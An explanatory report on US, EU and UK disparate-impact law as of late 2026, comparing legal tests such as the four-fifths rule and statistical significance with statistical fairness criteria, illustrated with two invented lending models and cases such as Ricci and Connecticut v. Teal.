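# Outcome-based fairness laws and whether a single deployed model can satisfy them together

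## What do effect-based laws and statistical fairness criteria ask for?

Outcome-based fairness laws are anti-discrimination rules under which a court judges a practice by its effects on protected groups. A protected group is people who share a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. The main American rules predate the widespread use of machine learning, but they apply to a bank or employer that decides with a predictive model just as they apply to one that decides with a written exam.

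Statisticians have their own definitions of equal treatment. Psychologists who studied educational tests proposed several in the 1960s and 1970s, according to the textbook chapter *Classification*, and researchers have by now proposed dozens. Each definition is an equation that compares rates between groups, and anyone with the right data can check whether it holds. A court instead works through a sequence of questions, only some of which can be answered with numbers, and the burden of proof passes from one side to the other. So a firm that uses one model on everybody can do well in a lawsuit and badly in a statistical audit of the same decisions, or the reverse.

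### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

In American law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal statute on employment discrimination, forbids it. Under *Title 42, § 2000e–2* of the U.S. Code, an employer may not refuse to hire someone "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". The plaintiff has to prove a discriminatory intent or motive.

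Under the disparate impact doctrine, a neutral practice is unlawful if it harms a protected group disproportionately and without sufficient justification, even without proof of discriminatory intent. The 1964 Act did not expressly ban such practices. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) traces the doctrine to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), which interpreted the Act as forbidding hiring and promotion practices that excluded minority workers and had no demonstrable relation to job performance. Congress added the doctrine to the statute in 1991.

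People disagree about what the doctrine is for. One view, set out in the textbook chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, is that it detects well-hidden intent through effects, which are easier to observe. The facts of *Griggs* fit this view, since the employer introduced aptitude tests for promotion on the day the Act took effect. The other view is distributive. It holds that if past injustice explains why one group does worse on a test, an employer should need a good reason to build on that disadvantage. This view seems to have lost ground over the years, though some people still hold it.

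European law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. *Fairness in AI* (Giannopoulos, Psalla and colleagues, 2024) describes direct discrimination as less favourable treatment on the basis of a protected trait, and indirect discrimination as a neutral rule that puts people with such a trait at a disproportionate disadvantage. A decision-maker can justify such a rule by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and passes a proportionality test, meaning it is necessary for that aim and proportionate to it.

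In June 2026 the US Justice Department concluded that the federal guidelines on disparate impact in employment are unconstitutional, but its opinion does not amend Title VII (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026).

### The three-step test

A disparate impact case under Title VII has up to three steps. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) illustrate the same sequence with a rejected loan applicant.

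The applicant must first show a disparity, such as the lender approving women less often than men. The usual measure is the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Under the four-fifths rule, a long-standing US guideline, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact. The applicant must also tie the disparity to a particular practice. If the elements of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the statute allows a court to treat the whole process as one practice.

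The burden then moves to the defendant, who can argue business necessity, meaning that the practice serves a legitimate need. In employment, the statute requires the practice to be "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". A lender might argue that its model predicts default with reasonable accuracy. This defence works only against claims about effects, and Title VII expressly rules it out against claims of intentional discrimination.

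If the defence succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by producing a less discriminatory alternative, which is another practice or model that meets the same need with a smaller disparity. For the rejected borrower, that might be a scoring model that is as accurate as the lender's but has a smaller gap in approval rates. In an employment case, the employer must also have refused to adopt the alternative. Plaintiffs find it hard to produce an alternative because they rarely know the business well enough to say what else it could have done.

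The exams in *Ricci* illustrate the opening step. In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, held promotion exams for firefighters. On the captain exam, 16 of 25 white candidates passed (64 percent), compared with 3 of 8 Black candidates and 3 of 8 Hispanic candidates (37.5 percent each), an impact ratio of 0.59. The groups were small, and one more Black pass would have raised the ratio for Black candidates to 0.78. On the lieutenant exam, the ratios were 0.54 for Black candidates and 0.34 for Hispanic candidates. The U.S. Supreme Court called the adverse impact significant, but held that such a gap by itself is far from proof that the city would have lost a disparate impact case. The record gave no strong reason to think that the exams were unrelated to the job or that the city had turned down an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative.

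New Haven still lost, because white and Hispanic firefighters who had passed the exam sued for disparate treatment after the city threw out the results over the racial gap. Trying to avoid liability for disparate impact can therefore create liability for disparate treatment.

A statistical gap is therefore enough to start a case but not to decide it. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* summarizes the test as requiring a disparate impact to be both unjustified and avoidable, and neither condition is a rate that an auditor could calculate from a table of decisions.

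### From a score to a decision

Most predictive models produce a score rather than a decision, and somebody sets a cutoff that turns the score into a yes or a no. For example, body mass index is a score computed from height and weight, and it becomes a classification only when a doctor treats everyone above 30 as at risk of diabetes. With credit models, a developer often builds the model and a separate firm, the deployer (the bank), uses it to make decisions about people.

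The right cutoff depends on how much a default costs compared with what a repaid loan earns. If the two are equal and the score is an accurate probability of repayment, the lender should approve everyone above 50%. But a default usually costs far more than a repaid loan earns. *Classification* uses the example of a cost six times the gain. The lender then expects to make money only if the probability of repayment, p, satisfies p > 6(1 − p), which puts the cutoff at 6/7, or about 86%. Two banks with different costs can therefore use the same score and make quite different decisions, with quite different gaps between groups. Selection rates describe these decisions, which are what applicants experience, but some of the statistical criteria apply to the score instead, and people often confuse the two.

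A small invented example helps to fix the vocabulary. A lender has 2,000 applicants, 1,000 each in protected groups A and B. In A, 600 would repay a loan; in B, 400 would. The base rate, the share of a group that has the outcome the model predicts, is thus 0.60 in A and 0.40 in B. Suppose that the lender approves 600 applicants from A, of whom 480 go on to repay. Four rates describe what happened to group A:

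- The selection rate is 600 out of 1,000, or 0.60.
- The true positive rate is the share of good borrowers who get a loan: 480 out of 600, or 0.80.
- The false positive rate is the share of bad borrowers who get one: 120 out of 400, or 0.30.
- Precision is the share of approved borrowers who repay: 480 out of 600, or 0.80.

"Positive" here means that a person would repay. Many lending models label default as the positive outcome, which swaps the meanings of false positive and false negative, so comparing two audits requires knowing which outcome each one labels positive.

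### Four criteria

Each of the main statistical criteria requires one or two of these quantities to match across groups. In the table, G is the applicant's group, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay, D = 1 means the lender approves, and R is the score.

| Criterion | In words | Formally |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Equal selection rates | P(D = 1 given G) is the same in every group |
| Equalized odds | Equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates | P(D = 1 given Y = 1, G) and P(D = 1 given Y = 0, G) are each the same in every group |
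| Predictive parity | Equal precision | P(Y = 1 given D = 1, G) is the same in every group |
| Calibration within groups | A score of 70% means a 70% repayment rate in every group | P(Y = 1 given R = r, G) = r for every score r and every group |

The technical literature also sorts criteria into three families: independence, separation and sufficiency. Independence includes demographic parity, and separation is equalized odds when the decision is yes or no. Benger and Ligett, in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, match sufficiency to calibration within subgroups. For a yes-or-no decision, predictive parity is one half of sufficiency, and the other half concerns the people the lender turns down.

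Demographic parity is the only one of the four criteria that does not depend on who would repay. Its defenders hold that groups have an equal claim to the good being allocated. The standard worry is that a company can satisfy it by hiring at the same rate from both groups, but carefully from one and carelessly from the other, which sets the second group up to perform badly and earn a poor record.

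Equalized odds compares borrowers who repay with others who repay, and borrowers who default with others who default, so it permits a gap in approvals that follows from a gap in repayment. It adds attention to who is harmed by the model's mistakes. Critics reply that when base rates differ, even the best possible predictor will generally have unequal error rates, so forcing them to match means predicting worse for somebody than the lender could. A second objection, which I find harder to answer in practice than in theory, is that the recorded outcome may itself reflect past injustice, in which case equal error rates measured against it prove little.

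Predictive parity and calibration within groups reflect the lender's point of view: a decision or a score should mean the same thing whoever receives it. If a score is calibrated, seven in ten of the people in a group who score 70% repay, but this doesn't show whether a particular applicant will. Calibration often takes little effort to achieve. *Classification* gives the example of an ordinary model fitted to US census data to predict income, which was close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes without any special effort. A developer who promises calibration may therefore be promising little more than standard practice.

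### Two models for one lender

The lender is choosing between two models. Both treat group A as described above and differ only in how they treat group B. Model 1 has the same error rates for B as for A.

| Model 1 | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 600 | 400 |
| Approved | 600 | 500 |
| Approved and repay | 480 | 320 |
| Approved and default | 120 | 180 |
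| Rejected, would have repaid | 120 | 80 |
| Selection rate | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Model 2 gives B the same precision as A.

| Model 2 | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would repay | 600 | 400 |
| Approved | 600 | 400 |
| Approved and repay | 480 | 320 |
| Approved and default | 120 | 80 |
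| Rejected, would have repaid | 120 | 80 |
| Selection rate | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Neither model passes everything, and they fail in different places.

| Test | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Fails (0.60 and 0.50) | Fails (0.60 and 0.40) |
| Four-fifths rule | Passes (impact ratio 0.83) | Fails (impact ratio 0.67) |
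| Equalized odds | Passes | Fails on false positives (0.30 and 0.13) |
| Predictive parity | Fails (0.80 and 0.64) | Passes |
| Calibration within groups | Depends on the score | Depends on the score |

The last row is open because calibration is a property of scores, and the tables record only decisions. Suppose the score behind Model 1 takes four values. In A, 600 people score 80% and 400 score 30%. In B, 100 score 80%, 400 score 60%, 150 score 30% and 350 score 10%. If people at each score repay at exactly that rate, the score is perfectly calibrated in both groups, and the totals are correct, with 600 good borrowers in A and 400 in B. A single cutoff at 50% reproduces Model 1. Precision still differs, because everyone approved in A scored 80% while most of those approved in B scored 60%. The score behind Model 2 could also be calibrated, with 400 people in B at 80%, 100 at 30% and 500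 at 10%. If a developer assured the bank only that the score was calibrated, the bank could not tell which of the two models it was buying.

Both models approve 320 of the 400 good borrowers in B. Model 1 approves 100 more borrowers in the group than the other model does, and all 100 of them default. Those loans account for the whole rise in the impact ratio from 0.67 to 0.83, and they lower overall accuracy from 80% to 75%. With other pairs of models, a smaller disparity need not come from bad loans, but the impact ratio alone doesn't show whether it does.

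A real lender could not fill in these tables. Laufer and colleagues point out that a lender can calculate selection rates from just the model's decisions and the applicants' demographic data, whereas repayment can take years to observe and may be visible only for people who got a loan. The lender would then have to guess how many rejected applicants would have repaid, and the true and false positive rates depend on that guess. Precision is easier to measure because it covers only approved borrowers, but the lender still has to wait for them to repay or default.

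Because the groups' base rates differ, no third model could keep group A's results as they are and satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity.

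## Which effect-based laws apply to a model at the end of 2026?

At the end of 2026, an American firm can still lose a lawsuit over a model's effects, but the plaintiff will probably be a private party or a state rather than the federal government. Congress has not changed the main statutes, but the federal agencies that enforce them have turned away from cases based on effects alone. The European Union and Britain still prohibit indirect discrimination, and the EU has added rules for developers that mostly do not apply yet.

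The hypothetical lender's Model 2 from the previous section approves group B at two-thirds the rate of group A. Whether anyone can sue the lender over that ratio depends on where its applicants live and whether the loans are for houses or cars.

### What private plaintiffs can still do

Title VII provides the strongest basis for a claim, because its text expressly covers disparate impact. A rejected applicant first files a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, and can sue once the agency issues a notice of the right to sue. The agency may decline to pursue the charge, but it cannot block the lawsuit. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026), by a former EEOC chair, describes civil rights law as one of the few tools available against discriminatory hiring software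 until Congress legislates on AI. If the applicant wins, a court can order back pay and a change of practice, but not the compensatory or punitive damages available in cases about intent.

The Fair Housing Act covers home sales, rentals and mortgages. Its text does not mention disparate impact, but the Supreme Court held 5–4 in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the Act permits disparate-impact claims. Plaintiffs can sue without first filing with an agency. The Act should be the invented lender's main concern if it makes home loans.

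For lending outside housing, such as car loans, the main federal statute is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Of the three federal statutes, it is clearly the weakest basis for a claim about effects. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the act covers effects. Lenders long assumed that it did, because Regulation B, the federal rules that implement the act, recognized an "effects test". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed that test in a rule that it published on 22 April 2026 and that took effect on 21 July. A rejected borrower can still ask a judge to read the statute differently, and since 2024 federal judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. But the act also protects creditors who follow an official Bureau rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down.

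The law is less settled on whether a plaintiff can sue the developer. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man who said he had applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's hiring software sued Workday rather than the employers. In July 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let his disparate impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. The judge did not decide whether the software discriminated, but the ruling means a developer can't assume that only its customers will be sued.

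### How the federal agencies withdrew

The withdrawal began on 23 April 2025, when President Trump issued an executive order telling agencies to deprioritize enforcing any statute or regulation to the extent that it imposes disparate impact liability. An executive order cannot amend a statute. In September 2025, the Associated Press reported that the EEOC was closing pending charges based only on disparate impact.

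The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, renounced disparate-impact discrimination cases in August 2026. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the commission said that claims without discriminatory intent exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race. In a June 2026 opinion, the Justice Department took a similar view of the EEOC's guidelines. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports that the opinion drew on a Supreme Court decision about Alabama's electoral maps, so the department was extending a voting case to employment rather than applying a ruling on Title VII.

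How much a withdrawal matters depends on who else can sue. It matters most under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organizations that receive federal money. The Supreme Court has read the statute itself to forbid only intentional discrimination, and the ban on unjustified effects came from agency regulations. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), private plaintiffs cannot sue to enforce those regulations. When the Justice Department deleted the effects provisions from its own Title VI regulations in December 2025, nobody was left to enforce them against the organizations it funds. The Transportation Department did the same by rule in June 2026. Under Title VII, by contrast, one potential opponent has withdrawn, but all the others can still sue employers.

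The EEOC is also withdrawing guidance that employers used to interpret the statute. In October 2026 it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records, which set out best practices for screening applicants with a criminal history (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, the 1978 document that contains the four-fifths rule, will probably be rescinded next. The EEOC put their rescission on its regulatory agenda in July 2026, which the law firm Ogletree Deakins described as a statement of intent and not a change in existing law. By October the agency had sent a proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. If the guidelines are rescinded, an impact ratio of 0.67 will still not be safe, because a plaintiff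 will be able to show a disparity with other statistics. But employers will lose a familiar benchmark and find it harder to know in advance which ratios are safe.

### Colorado's first law and the lawsuit against it

Colorado tried to make firms look for discriminatory effects before anyone complained, which no federal statute does. In 2024 its legislature passed Senate Bill 24-205, the first comprehensive state law on AI. The law covered systems that were a substantial factor in "consequential decisions", such as those about hiring, lending and housing. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". Deployers also had to adopt a risk management policy and complete impact assessments, and developers had to tell the attorney general about discrimination risks they learned of.

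Colorado's definition of algorithmic discrimination included "unlawful differential treatment or impact", so effects counted, but only if they were unlawful. Colorado set no ratio or error rate at which a disparity became unlawful, so a firm would have had to look to other discrimination law for the threshold. The main new element was therefore the duty to investigate.

The law never took effect. Governor Jared Polis had reservations when he signed it, and the legislature postponed its start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. On 9 April 2026 xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued the state's attorney general, Philip Weiser. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), xAI argued that the law was unconstitutional because it compelled speech, regulated conduct outside Colorado, was too vague and denied equal protection. The law exempted discrimination intended to "increase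 diversity or redress historical discrimination", and xAI based its equal protection claim on this exemption, arguing that the state was approving one kind of discrimination while forbidding another.

The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. In its complaint, quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the department argued that deployers facing liability for disparities would adjust their systems to remove them, until "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". Calibration here means tuning results to group proportions, which is close to demographic parity and largely unrelated to calibration within groups. The department's prediction is plausible, since a selection rate is the easiest thing for a firm worried about liability to check and adjust. But the department overstated the law, which required reasonable care but did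 not require equal rates.

No judge has ruled on these issues. Three days after the department joined, the court granted a request to pause the case and barred the attorney general from starting enforcement. By then the state was preparing a replacement law.

### What replaced it

Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May 2026. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) describes the bill as repealing and reenacting the earlier law with new requirements. The new law applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 in seven areas: education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential government services.

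Colorado's new act drops the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination, along with the mandatory impact assessments, risk policies and annual reviews. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains that the act instead provides that existing state law, such as the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, applies to decisions that an automated system materially influences. A firm's exposure to effects claims is therefore the same as it was under the older statute. Colorado courts look to Title VII when interpreting the state's employment provisions, so an effects claim is available there in principle. The FTC has suggested in a proposed policy statement that federal law may override even this version of the act.

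The new act mostly adds disclosure requirements. Suppose a Colorado bank buys Model 2. The developer has to give the bank documentation on the model's intended uses, categories of training data, and known limitations and risks. The bank has to notify applicants that it uses an automated system. When it rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's role in it. The applicant can then correct inaccurate data and ask for a human to reconsider, where that is commercially reasonable. Creditors that already send similar notices under federal law may be able to adapt them. These rules don't require the bank to calculate an impact ratio, so a rejected applicant from group B would not learn that the bank approves her group at two-thirds the rate of another.

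Under the act, a court hearing a civil case under the state's discrimination laws divides liability between developer and deployer by relative fault, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* explains. A developer generally escapes liability if the deployer used the model outside its documented purpose, for example by screening tenants with a score built for car loans. Neither party can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. This gives developers a reason to document narrow intended uses and deployers a reason to read that documentation.

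Only the attorney general can enforce the notice and documentation duties, normally after giving the firm 60 days to fix the problem, and penalties run up to $20,000 per violation. It is unclear when he can start. The April court order applies to the new act because it covers replacement legislation from the same session. The order bars him from pursuing any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on any request by xAI for a preliminary injunction, and the docket showed no such request by 16 November 2026.

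The order's wording suggests that xAI's deadline falls 28 days after the adoption of final rules, and Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* also presents it that way. Davis Wright Tremaine had instead counted 28 days from the signing of the new act, which put the deadline at 11 June. The Colorado Attorney General's Office filed proposed rules in August and took comments until 26 October, and the act requires it to adopt rules on the disclosures by 1 January. On that timetable, xAI could wait until late January to file. Unless the court changes its order, the attorney general would then be unable to act on violations from the first weeks, and perhaps months, of 2027, even after the pause ends. The order does not stop a private plaintiff from suing under the older discrimination statute.

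Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that the attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" but has not defined them, and that the promise does not bind him later. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations.

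### How other states differ

Texas went furthest towards requiring intent. Its AI law, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and provides that a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Texas employers must still comply with Title VII, so the intent requirement limits only their liability under the state law.

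Illinois chose nearly the opposite wording. Since the same date, its Human Rights Act has prohibited employers from using AI in hiring, promotion or dismissal if it "has the effect" of subjecting workers to discrimination. The act also prohibits using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. Workers can file a complaint with the state's human rights department and eventually sue.

California and New Jersey issued regulations under their existing discrimination laws. California's employment regulations on automated decision systems took effect in October 2025 and confirm that using a hiring tool can be illegal because of its effects. They also treat a firm that screens applicants for an employer as the employer's agent, the theory the judge accepted in the Workday case. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules in December 2025 that cover housing and lending as well as jobs, so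 the hypothetical car lender would face a claim there that has become doubtful under federal law.

California has a second set of rules, under its privacy law, that is easy to confuse with the first. These rules apply from 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's act (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They cover matters such as notice and opting out, so a firm could fully comply with them while running a model with a large disparity.

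Connecticut amended its discrimination statute so that an employer cannot defend itself by saying that an automated system made the decision. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) dates that change to 1 October 2026. Connecticut also lets courts give credit for bias testing, and New York City requires bias audits of some hiring tools.

Some states openly oppose the federal withdrawal. In September 2026, the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states, including California, Illinois and New York, issued *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They describe disparate impact liability as longstanding and constitutional, and argue that neither the President nor federal agencies can rewrite laws that Congress passed. They note in a footnote that the guidance creates no new obligations. It is useful to developers as a list of states where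 a public enforcer may still bring a case, but the list is incomplete. New Jersey, which has some of the most detailed rules in the country, did not sign, and neither did Colorado or Connecticut.

### The European Union and Britain

EU law regulates effects by prohibiting indirect discrimination, through several directives that member states turn into national law. For race and ethnic origin, the prohibition covers employment, education, housing and services such as lending. For sex, it covers employment and most services. For age, disability, religion and sexual orientation, it covers only employment, although many countries go further. A bank whose credit model disadvantages older applicants may therefore face no claim under EU law, while a recruiter whose model does the same would.

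Claimants sue in national courts, often with help from a public equality body. They have to present facts from which a court can presume discrimination, and the defendant must then disprove it or justify the practice. The directives have no equivalent of the four-fifths rule. The test is whether a practice "would put" members of a group at a particular disadvantage, so a claimant may not need statistics on decisions already made.

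Britain kept this approach after leaving the EU. Section 19 of the Equality Act 2010 prohibits indirect discrimination by employers and service providers, among others, unless they can justify the practice. Employment claims go to a tribunal and most claims about services to a county court. Public bodies also have a duty to consider equality in advance. In *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled against a police force over its live facial recognition, partly because the force had never tried to satisfy itself that the software was free of racial or sex bias. The developer had kept details of its training data confidential, and the court found no proof that the software was biased, but the force's failure to check was enough to breach the duty.

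The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation on AI products, is closer to Colorado's abandoned law than to the directives because it requires action before anyone is harmed. It classes systems for recruitment, credit scoring and several other uses as high-risk. Their developers must examine training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The act does not name a fairness criterion or set a permitted gap, so a developer who finds that Model 2 has an impact ratio of 0.67 would have to use the discrimination directives to judge whether that is acceptable.

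These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The act's bans on a few practices have applied since February 2025. Until the high-risk duties begin, a European who objects to a model's effects must rely mainly on the older law.

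| Law | Who enforces it | Can effects alone trigger scrutiny? |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII (US employment) | Private plaintiffs; the EEOC has withdrawn from effects cases | Yes |
| Fair Housing Act (US housing and mortgages) | Private plaintiffs; federal agencies are under orders to deprioritize effects cases | Yes |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US lending) | Private plaintiffs; the CFPB and other agencies | Doubtful since July 2026 |
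| FTC Act (US business practices) | FTC | No, under the policy of August 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189, from January 2027 | Attorney general, currently under a court-ordered pause | Not by itself; existing state discrimination law still applies |
| Texas AI law | Attorney general | No, the state must prove intent |
| Illinois Human Rights Act (employment) | State agency and private plaintiffs | Yes |
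| California employment regulations | State agency and private plaintiffs | Yes |
| New Jersey disparate impact rules | State agency and private plaintiffs | Yes |
| Connecticut discrimination statute (employment) | State agency and private plaintiffs | As under existing state law; automation is no defence |
| EU equality directives | Private claimants in national courts; equality bodies | Yes |
| UK Equality Act 2010 | Private claimants; the Equality and Human Rights Commission | Yes |
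| EU AI Act, high-risk duties from December 2027 | National market surveillance authorities | Developers must look for bias, but a disparity alone is not a violation |

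## Which statistical criterion does each legal test measure?

No discrimination statute names a statistical criterion, but courts and agencies compare specific statistics at certain steps of a case. A claimant usually starts by showing a gap in selection rates, which is a departure from demographic parity. The defence that a test is job-related depends on how well its scores predict performance, which is closer to calibration. No step requires equal error rates, although some scholars think the law should consider error rates.

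### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule amounts to demographic parity with a tolerance of 20%. Under the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the rule, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers, or if a recruitment drive brought in unusual applicants from one group.

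The 80% figure has no deep justification. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace it to Californian guidance from 1972 but find no official explanation for it. According to an anecdotal account of the drafting, 80% was a compromise between a camp that wanted 70% and one that wanted 90%, and the rule spared enforcement staff from running a statistical test in every case. When the federal agencies adopted the rule, the EEOC had up to 80,000 investigations a year and needed a way to choose among them. The agencies wrote that the rule was "not intended as a legal definition".

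Computer scientists later turned the four-fifths rule into a definition of disparate impact. Under a 2015 definition now built into popular fairness software, a dataset "has disparate impact" if the ratio of the groups' selection rates is 0.8 or less. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022), an earlier version of the same paper, lists three changes from the original rule. The definition treats evidence of disparate impact as disparate impact itself, applies to any decision rather than only employment, and compares groups with the majority instead of the most selected group. The software also leaves out most of what a court would consider, such as whether the practice caused the gap and whether the employer can justify the practice.

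Watkins and Chen are right that the 80% rule is one screening guideline and not the legal doctrine itself. The federal lending regulations, for example, do not mention it. But Watkins and Chen go too far when they write that only regulators use the rule, and only out of court. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court cited it when finding that New Haven's pass rates were unequal enough to establish a prima facie case of disparate impact.

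### Statistical significance

Courts generally give more weight to tests of statistical significance, which estimate how easily chance alone could produce a gap. For large groups, the usual calculation is

z = (s_A − s_B) / √[s(1 − s)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

where s_A and s_B are the two groups' selection rates, s is the rate for both groups together, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants. The result is the size of the gap in standard deviations. In two cases from 1977, *Castaneda v. Partida* and *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, the Supreme Court suggested that chance becomes an unlikely explanation beyond two or three standard deviations. For small groups, statisticians use Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability directly.

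New Haven's captain exam clearly fails the four-fifths rule, with an impact ratio of 0.59, but the gap is not statistically significant in such a small sample. Of the 25 white and 8 Black candidates, 19 passed. If those passes had been distributed at random, regardless of race, Fisher's test gives about a 24% chance of a split at least as unlikely as the actual one.

The invented lender's Model 1 has the opposite result. Its impact ratio of 0.83 passes the four-fifths rule, but with 1,000 applicants in each group, the gap between approval rates of 60% and 50% is 4.5 standard deviations. A lender that chose Model 1 to stay above 0.8 would still give a plaintiff strong statistical evidence. With only 100 applicants in each group, the same gap would be 1.4 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant.

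The measures disagree because an impact ratio measures the size of a gap, while a significance test measures how strong the evidence is that the gap isn't due to chance. Significance alone is a poor guide for models that process very large numbers of people. If a hiring platform had a million applicants in each group and selected about half of them, a gap of 0.14 percentage points would reach two standard deviations. Almost any model would fail a significance test at that scale, so a sensible court would also consider the size of the gap.

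Not every court relies on the ratio of selection rates. *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014) concerned a hair test for drugs that the Boston police gave to their officers. About 1.3% of Black officers tested positive for cocaine, compared with just under 0.3% of white officers. The ratio of their pass rates was 0.99, but a federal appeals court held that the gap was enough for the first step of a disparate-impact claim because it was statistically significant. The court declined to require that the gap also be large in practical terms. Watkins and colleagues point out that comparing rejection rates instead of selection rates gives a different ratio. In this case, Black officers failed at more than four times the white rate.

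All these calculations depend on whom the court counts. Watkins and Chen note that if the fire department hires too few women in Brooklyn, the comparison could be with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City, and that some plaintiffs have lost because they chose too broad a population. The plaintiff must also connect the gap to the practice. A June 2026 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, would make this harder by requiring strong proof that the practice itself, not outside factors or the employer's other practices, caused the disparity. The statute already requires causation, so the dispute is over how much evidence is enough.

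### *Connecticut v. Teal* and decisions made in stages

Employers often select people in several stages, and a balanced final result does not excuse discrimination at any one stage. The Supreme Court held this in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a case about promotions to supervisor in a state welfare department. Candidates first had to pass a written exam, and the state then chose among those who passed.

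| | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the exam | 48 | 259 | |
| Passed | 26 (54%) | 206 (80%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted | 11 (23%) | 35 (14%) | 1.70 |

Four Black employees who had failed the exam sued. The state replied that Black candidates had done better than white candidates overall. The Court rejected this "bottom line" defence by 5–4. The majority reasoned that Title VII protects individuals, and that an employee whom the exam had excluded gained nothing when the state promoted other Black employees. Justice Lewis Powell dissented, arguing that plaintiffs prove disparate impact with figures about groups, so the Court had little reason to disregard the figures for the group as a whole.

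Under the more lenient Uniform Guidelines, agencies usually take no action against an employer whose whole process has no adverse impact, even if one stage does. This policy does not bind private plaintiffs.

An employer that screens résumés with a model and then offsets the resulting group disparity at the interview stage is in much the same position as Connecticut. An auditor who compared only the final hires would miss the disparity, even though the model might be illegal. The auditor should calculate selection rates at every stage that eliminates applicants.

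It is less clear whether *Teal* applies to the individual inputs of a model. A model may combine hundreds of inputs into one score, and usually no single input eliminates anyone. Powell suggested that employers could avoid the ruling by combining test results with other factors in one decision. Because the statute lets a court treat inseparable elements as one practice, a plaintiff challenging such a model would probably have to show a disparity in its decisions rather than in one of its inputs.

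### Job-relatedness and equal prediction

Once the plaintiff has proved a disparity, the parties argue over what the scores predict. Burrows writes that under the Civil Rights Act, the question is the same for any screening device: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Selection rates don't show this, because a test can select both groups equally and predict nothing, or select them very unequally and predict well.

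The Uniform Guidelines recognize three kinds of evidence that a test is valid. Evidence of criterion-related validity shows that scores correlate with work behaviour. Evidence of content validity shows that the test is a representative sample of the job, such as a typing test for typists. Evidence of construct validity shows that the test measures a trait that matters for the job. Only the criterion-related method necessarily produces data on how scores relate to later performance, so an employer can defend a test without finding out whether it is calibrated.

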